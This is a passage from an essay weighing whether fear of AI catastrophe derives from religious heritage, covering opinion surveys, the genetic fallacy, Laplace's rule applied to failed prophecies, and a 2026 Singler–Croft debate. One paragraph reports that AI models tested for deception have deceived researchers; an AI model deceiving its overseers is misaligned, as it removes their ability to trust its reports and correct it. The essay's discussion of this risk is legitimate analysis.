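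The countries most optimistic about AI don't share a religion. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in a yearly report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, places Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. More than 80 percent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Malaysia and Indonesia are mainly Muslim, Thailand is mainly Buddhist and Singapore has no majority religion. Perhaps people in these countries expect good things from technology because of their recent economic growth.

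Much of the worry in these polls is economic and has little to do with the end of the world. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries was partly about work, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. An office worker in Toronto has more reason than a farmer in Kenya to think a chatbot might take their job. If such worries make up most of Western concern, the heritage thesis is an explanation for a different fear.

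### People who expect the world to end

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems, because believers and unbelievers in one country share a government and an economy. *End of world beliefs are common*, by the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan, examines whether people who expect the world to end respond differently to global dangers. The team developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

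The questionnaire measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control people feel they personally have, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one kind of risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and rated its severity and how much harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

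Nearly a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to say that God would bring about the end, and tended to see it as good. People with no religion mostly rejected both ideas and thought the end was further off. But all the groups agreed that humans will play an important part in the fate of the species. "This was as true for the religious as it was for the non-religious," Billet said in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

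People who thought the end of the world was near judged the risks more severe and supported more extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause it also saw greater risks. People who expected God to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent disaster. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

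Religious belief therefore seems to affect fear in two opposite ways. An evangelical may think that the end of the world is close, which is associated with more alarm, and that God controls it, which is associated with less interest in stopping it. Campaigners who want governments to halt the training of more powerful AI think that the end is close and that humans are the cause, which requires no religious belief. Billet and colleagues also found, and couldn't easily explain, that people who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk yet supported more extreme action against it.

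The study provides limited evidence about AI. Unregulated AI was only one example of a technological risk, and because each participant was randomly assigned one of five kinds of risk, only about 280 would have read about technology. The researchers also measured people's current beliefs, whereas the heritage thesis is mostly about what remains after people stop believing. A programmer who grew up evangelical and became an atheist would count as nonreligious. Finally, a survey taken at one time can't establish whether the beliefs cause the reactions or whether frightening news makes people think the end is near.

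### Thoughts of God and trust in machines

Some studies of everyday trust in AI have found that religion increases it. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations about food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures, and relied less on human advice. Data on automated financial advice from 53,563 people in 21 countries pointed the same way. The researchers favored the explanation that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes. They also tested whether God and AI seem alike because both are mysterious, and found no support for that.

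The experiments have not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments but not the other three, following the original procedures closely. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03 or less for four of the five, statistically no different from zero. Moore and colleagues couldn't explain why the published effects failed to appear. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, pointed to how faithfully participants had followed the instructions and to what they already thought of AI. Until somebody shows that these factors restore the effect, the experiments are poor evidence that thinking about God changes attitudes to machines.

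Among students in Poland and the United Kingdom, the more religious also trusted AI more, according to *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*. This runs against the heritage thesis, but it is only a correlation in a narrow group. Someone who accepts a machine's advice on a mutual fund may also still think a superintelligence would be dangerous.

AI might also affect religion, which would complicate all such comparisons. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI had weaker religious conviction afterward. If this happens outside the laboratory, people who follow AI closely will tend to be less religious for that reason alone. A survey could then find that unbelievers know the most about AI's dangers, but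 this would not show that unbelief had made them afraid.

### When AI researchers expect it

AI researchers know the technology better than the public, and they come from many countries. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2018) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 replies. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America.

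The North Americans' date was 44 years later, but it should have been earlier if a Christian culture had made researchers expect such a transformation soon. This counts against the idea that Western researchers are unusually prone to think the change is near. However, the survey took place in 2016, before the systems that have since changed many researchers' minds, and a date doesn't measure fear, since a person can expect thinking machines soon and look forward to them.

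### What would confirm the thesis

To confirm the thesis, pollsters would have to ask about human extinction or loss of control, because worry about jobs can be explained without religion. They would also have to find that people with a Christian or Jewish upbringing, including those who have left their faith, are more afraid than others with the same income, trust in government and experience of AI. That fear would have to be of AI in particular, not of new technology or disasters in general.

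Polls so far have not established that fear of AI follows religious heritage. The strongest support comes from comparisons between countries, where a gap remains after roughly adjusting for income. The evidence on individuals is weakest, because the few studies of religious belief measure something other than fear of AI catastrophe, and their results are mixed.

South Korea would be a good place to test whether fear of AI follows religious heritage. About a fifth of its people were Protestant in the 2015 census, many of them evangelical, and they share a government, an economy and the daily news with Buddhists and people of no religion. If Korean Protestants were clearly more afraid of AI catastrophe than other Koreans of the same age and education, that would support the thesis better than any comparison of countries has. If they were no more afraid, the thesis's defenders would have to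 explain why a Christian upbringing has this effect in the United States but not in South Korea.

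## Does a religious origin count against a prediction?

Suppose a survey found that Korean Protestants fear AI catastrophe more than their Buddhist neighbors do. Some critics would take this as a reason to doubt the danger. A Protestant could reply that a religious upbringing had made people quicker to notice it. The survey couldn't settle this disagreement about what machines will do, because it would measure only what people believe.

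### The charge that AI risk is a religion

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, is a well-known version of the charge. Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a strange claim, using the example of visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will reach Earth in two years. On the "inside view", you question them about their evidence, and after an hour you may be completely convinced. On the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you decide they belong to a cult, however good their arguments are.

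He then looks at AI from the inside and raises eleven objections. For example, great intelligence may not give much power over others, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. A brilliant machine might also lack ambition, like Cegłowski's brilliant roommate, who mostly played video games. Looking from the outside, he sees a substitute for faith. People who don't believe in God imagine building something equivalent, so that "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". The machine they imagine knows everything, can do anything, and is either kind or the Devil. They believe time is short, and they need money. He also counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal.

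Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, made a harsher version of the charge in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He called the movement against AI risk an apocalypse cult and complained that nobody could test its claims. In 2025 Sigal Samuel of Vox described Yudkowsky and Soares's case as more a worldview than an argument. Her complaint is milder but raises a similar problem, because people can fit almost any new fact into a worldview.

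Some critics in 2026 have extended the charge to the whole industry. The Catholic Herald (2026) observed that AI's promoters keep moving its benefits into the future, and concluded, "This is not engineering – it's eschatology!" It added that boosters and doomers both assume AI is the central event of the age.

### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". Fred Hoyle, an astronomer who thought the universe had no beginning, suspected that such theories owed their appeal to Genesis. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported faint radiation from every direction of the sky, which a hot early universe would have left behind. This radiation was evidence for such theories even if Hoyle was right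 about their appeal.

A warning in religious form can also concern a real danger. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) compares fears of AI with a sermon that Archbishop Wulfstan of York gave in 1014, in which he told the English that the world was "nearing the end". Wulfstan was wrong about the end of the world, but the Vikings were a real danger. They had burned Oxford, and the king had fled to Normandy after an earlier attempt to drive them away with three days of national prayer had failed.

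Cegłowski mostly avoids the fallacy, since he gives his eleven objections separately and says only that the movement's character should make people hesitate. Some of the traits he mentions are still poor evidence. People who had discovered a real threat to humanity would also be in a hurry and ask for money. The robes and the chanting are better evidence, because a group with a sound argument doesn't need them. Even then, the group's character doesn't determine whether its claim is true. The theorem named after the Pythagoreans is true, although ancient reports describe them as a secretive brotherhood that refused to eat beans.

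He is also wrong that anyone persuaded of AI risk has to accept a "basket" of other beliefs, including uploaded minds and the conquest of the galaxy. Max Tegmark, for example, fears AI but dismisses the hope of digital immortality.

The charge also assumes that a resemblance to religion is a defect. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler told Brickell that people find it comforting to discuss the big questions while ignoring religious answers. Singler also said that much talk about AI treats prayer and icons as "irrational vestiges of earlier stages of civilisation". A Christian who believes that Revelation is true has no reason to distrust a forecast because it resembles Revelation.

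### When an origin does matter

A better argument is that a belief is not evidence of its own truth if its origin would have produced it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. The belief may still be true. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may be at 20 degrees, but the reading isn't evidence of that, because it would be the same at any temperature. Similarly, if a Christian culture would have made Geoffrey Hinton afraid of machines whether or not they were dangerous, his fear is not evidence that they are dangerous or that they are safe.

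The argument works only if the origin produced the belief and has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. The origin doesn't have to be religious. Ball makes a similar case when he blames the AI industry for the story of extinction, since companies that gain from seeming powerful might tell that story whether or not it was true. But this explanation fits Jacob Coxon badly, since according to Gilman he resigned in protest after training leading models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. It doesn't fit I. J. Good at all, because he wrote about extermination by machines before there was an AI industry.

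Nobody has established that religion produced the fear of AI catastrophe in the people who shaped the idea. If it did, we would have to ask whether they would be just as afraid if the danger were imaginary, and the evidence on that is mixed. Samuel Butler warned of a machine takeover in 1863, when the most impressive machine he could name was a steamship, so people can evidently have the idea without having seen a dangerous machine. Gilman also repeats a complaint that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than ten percent for this decade had no visible basis.

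Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems, says that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed. We would expect this if they had seen something worrying, but also if frightened people were more likely to choose jobs in AI safety. A better test would follow the same researchers for years and record whether their estimates of the risk fall when the news is good, for instance when systems complete long projects and still let people interrupt them. Estimates that never changed, whatever the news, would not be evidence about the risk.

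How much a religious origin matters depends on why a person is worried. Someone who has followed the technical argument step by step can ignore where it came from, just as one can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. But most people can't check the argument and worry because Hinton and others do, so they have good reason to ask what made Hinton worry.

Religion could also have exaggerated a fear that it didn't create. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that an evangelical upbringing doubled their estimate of the odds. The corrected odds are 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. The corrected estimate would be near zero only if the researcher believed the upbringing accounted for almost all of the original one.

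### Debunking the optimists

The same argument applies to people who expect AI to bring paradise. When Kahn heard Elon Musk predict that "money won't matter in 2036", he at first took it as a serious economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision, like the biblical promise that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Thelot describes a similar promise that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from a mortal body.

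These hopes are easier to debunk than the fear, because we know why people would hold them even if they were false. Nearly everyone would like to escape death, whether or not it is possible, but few people want to hear that a machine will kill their children. Still, Musk's forecast has a date, so we can test it better by looking at the economy in 2036 than by studying his motives.

Rensin claims that the fear also comes from a wish. He thinks AI probably won't kill everyone but that people want it to, and he compares their promises to slow down with a drinker's oath to stop. This makes the theory hard to test, since both building AI and trying to halt it count as signs of the same desire. Rensin bases the theory on Sigmund Freud's explanations of suicide. But Freud didn't think a belief was false because it came from a wish. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he used "illusion" for a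 belief that owes a great deal to a wish, and noted that illusions sometimes come true, as when a poor girl imagines that a prince will marry her and one does.

People who dismiss both hope and fear have motives too. Andreessen would lose money if governments restricted AI, and his readers presumably don't want to die. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that he refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. A moderate forecast like his may be right, but sounding less religious doesn't make it more likely to be true.

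### Two hundred failures

Another argument doesn't depend on where a prediction came from. People have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't ended, so we should expect the next prediction to fail too. Thelot's list of more than 200 failed predictions lets us quantify this argument.

The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. Let *p* be the unknown share of such predictions that come true, and begin by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *p* gets a weight in proportion to that number. The average of *p* is then

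∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 200 failures this gives 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

That figure depends on two questionable assumptions. The rule first assumes that a prediction of the end has an even chance of coming true, which no sceptic believes. A sceptic who starts at 1 in 1,000, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on about a thousand earlier cases, ends at 1 in 1,200 after the 200 failures. Nearly all of this person's doubt comes from the starting estimate. The rule also treats the predictions as separate tests, but preachers who calculated dates from the same verses of Daniel were repeating one mistake. If the 200 predictions amount to only 20 separate tests, the answer rises to 1/22, or 4.5 percent.

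Suppose we accept 0.5 percent anyway, or odds of 1 to 201. That is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. To take account of evidence, we multiply those odds by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the warning were true than if it were false.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the warning is true | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is irrelevant) | 0.5% |
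| 10 | 5% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 201 | 50% |
| 1,809 | 90% |

Hubinger's ten percent therefore requires evidence about 22 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. The leaders of MIRI, who put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act, need evidence more than 1,800 times likelier. Someone who takes the record of failed prophecies seriously can accept Hubinger's estimate fairly easily, but needs extraordinary evidence to accept MIRI's.

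A convincing speech is weak evidence for a warning, because false warnings can be convincing too. Cegłowski says he is so easily persuaded that late-night radio used to convince him he was about to be abducted by a UFO. If a listener finds 90 percent of true warnings and 60 percent of false ones convincing, being convinced is only 1.5 times as likely when the warning is true. That raises the probability that the warning is true from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. An experiment provides much stronger evidence if its result would occur 60 percent of the time when the warning is true and 3 percent of the time when it is false. That result is 20 times as likely when the warning is true, so it raises the probability from 0.5 to 9 percent.

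In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Researchers have since tested AI models for deception, and some models have deceived them. Nobody knows exactly how much these results should raise the probability of the danger, since we would expect imperfect training to produce some deception even if AI were never going to kill anyone. Three separate findings, each three times likelier if the danger is real, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from about 0.5 percent to 12 percent. If all three reflected the same quirk in how companies train their models, they would count as one finding and raise the probability to only 1.5 percent.

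The result also depends on which predictions belong on the list. If AI warnings are like announcements that a godlike being is about to arrive, they belong with 200 failures. But they also resemble warnings about a new weapon, a new disease or an invader with better technology, and some of those came true. The Aztecs in 1519 would have badly misjudged their danger if they had gone by their own priests' poor record of prophecy. Suppose someone collected 20 such warnings and found that five were right. Laplace's rule would then give 6/22, or 27 percent, more than fifty times the earlier figure. Those disasters left survivors, so this isn't a fair estimate for extinction either. To choose between the lists, we have to examine the case for AI catastrophe itself and decide whether it works like a prophecy or like a technical warning.

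Even at 0.5 percent, the danger would be hard to ignore. Most people would refuse to board an airliner with that chance of crashing. Cegłowski rightly distrusts people who multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, but 1 in 202 is not a tiny probability.

### Why survivors never see a true prediction of extinction

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay that compares AI forecasts with evangelical ones, opens with the problem that if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it.

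If people on each of 1,000 planets make 200 predictions of extinction, each with a 1 percent chance of coming true, about 134 of the planets will survive. If each prediction has only a 0.01 percent chance on another 1,000 planets, about 980 will survive. Historians on every surviving planet in both groups will look back on 200 failed predictions. Each prediction was a hundred times more likely to come true in the first group, but the historians can't tell from this record alone which group they belong to.

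Some philosophers think the historians can still learn something from being alive. Of the 1,114 surviving planets, 88 percent are in the safer group, so historians who started out undecided should conclude that their planet is probably in that group. Others reply that the historians could never have found themselves on a dead planet, so they can learn nothing from being alive. The two sides disagree about how much survival should reassure the historians, but neither thinks it makes extinction more likely.

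Most of the failed prophecies can't be excused on the grounds that nobody would have been left to record a success. Hal Lindsey expected Christ to take believers into the sky and leave everyone else behind, and those left behind would have noticed. Other preachers expected a judgement or a new kingdom on earth, with people there to see it. These were not predictions of extinction, an idea that hardly anyone in the West held until two or three centuries ago. The long record of failed prophecies is therefore mostly about a different kind of event, and the much shorter record of extinction warnings could never have contained a success.

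When a record is useless, people can sometimes calculate instead. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. They had no earlier tests to consult, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski, who opens his talk with this story, points out that nobody could yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because we understand intelligence much less well than those physicists understood nuclear reactions.

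### The comparison with climate science

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that climate scientists have earned more trust than AI researchers. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly predicted warming and ten got the rate about right. AI research, by contrast, has a history of disappointments. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill found that most people in the field felt let down by the previous 25 years. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981 and ended in 1992 without much success.

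The essay therefore objects to the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century and about a 0.1 percent chance that climate change will. Ord counts extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as existential catastrophes. The essay compares him with evangelicals who neglect the climate because they expect the world to end first.

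The comparison does show how a frightening prediction can become credible. Climate scientists described a mechanism and made forecasts that others could check along the way. But the 17 models succeeded in predicting temperatures and did not test whether warming would destroy civilization. Their success doesn't conflict with Ord's low figure, because a danger can be certain and severe but still unlikely to kill everyone.

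The record of AI forecasts is also more mixed than the essay suggests. Most of the failed forecasts predicted useful machines too early, which casts doubt on the dates more than on the danger. Some forecasts were too cautious. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010, and the fastest machines passed that speed in the early 2000s. Moravec is one of Robert Geraci's main examples of an apocalyptic thinker, but his apocalyptic views evidently didn't prevent him from projecting a trend in hardware. That doesn't mean he was right about what such machines would do.

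The essay's author is 95 percent sure that AI predictions parallel religious narratives, but is uncertain how much this should reduce the predictions' credibility. The essay ends by describing AI as a real danger of a more familiar kind, a system that pursues one value at any cost. So even a critic who accepts the parallel and distrusts anything that looks like religion can describe the threat in non-religious terms.

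### Singler and Croft

Two weeks before Beth Singler and Steven Croft met at the Religion Media Centre in September 2026, researchers at AI companies warned that their products could kill everyone. The computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked that they would say this in public. According to Religion Media Centre's *Religion news 9 September 2026* (2026), she suggested that people stop using OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in protest if they really could do this. In *RMC Briefing*, Bowring (2026) announced Singler and Croft's debate as a discussion of how religion might help address the threat, so the organizers were treating religion as a possible source of help, whatever it had contributed to the fear.

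Singler asked why people keep describing AI as either salvation or annihilation. According to The Korea Daily, she said this mixture of hope and dread turns a tool into a transcendent being that decides humanity's fate. She also criticized investors, including Peter Thiel, who see any attempt to regulate AI or consider its environmental harm as an obstacle to progress. Her criticism of these investors may have prompted the headline in Peacock's bulletin, which linked resistance to AI's acceleration with the apocalypse, although the headline reads like a criticism of the people who resist.

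She doesn't treat apocalyptic language as a sign of error. In her earlier work, she argued that prophecies of doom were also moral criticism of how people behaved at the time, and that warnings about AI can serve the same purpose. Such a prophecy can be worth hearing even if the disaster never comes.

Croft, who had worked on AI in the House of Lords, was more concerned about neglect. He said that politicians had failed for a decade to take the warnings seriously, and that Britain had changed governments and prime ministers too often for Parliament to keep its attention on the subject. AI, he said, had spread through warfare, health care and education faster than the public could discuss it. He added that the pace had surprised even the companies, which kept revising their forecasts. If he is right, *The Catholic Herald* was wrong to suggest that AI has simply been a promise its promoters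 keep postponing.

Singler and Croft disagreed less than a debate implies, since Singler was talking about how people describe the danger and Croft about what they should do. But how people describe the danger could affect how they respond to it. Americans who expect God to end the world are less willing to support extreme measures against disaster, and people who think of superintelligence as a god might likewise decide that resistance is pointless. That would be bad for Croft's cause, though nobody seems to have tested whether it happens.

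Croft's examples have a weakness too. The use of AI in war and schools is a good reason for politicians to pay attention, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Mbah reports in *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* that Croft's farewell speech to the Lords in July 2026 made his main proposal, that governments must remain sovereign over AI for the sake of the common good. That proposal doesn't depend on extinction being likely. A politician could agree with it whether the chance of catastrophe was Hubinger's ten percent or the half a percent that 200 failed prophecies would suggest.
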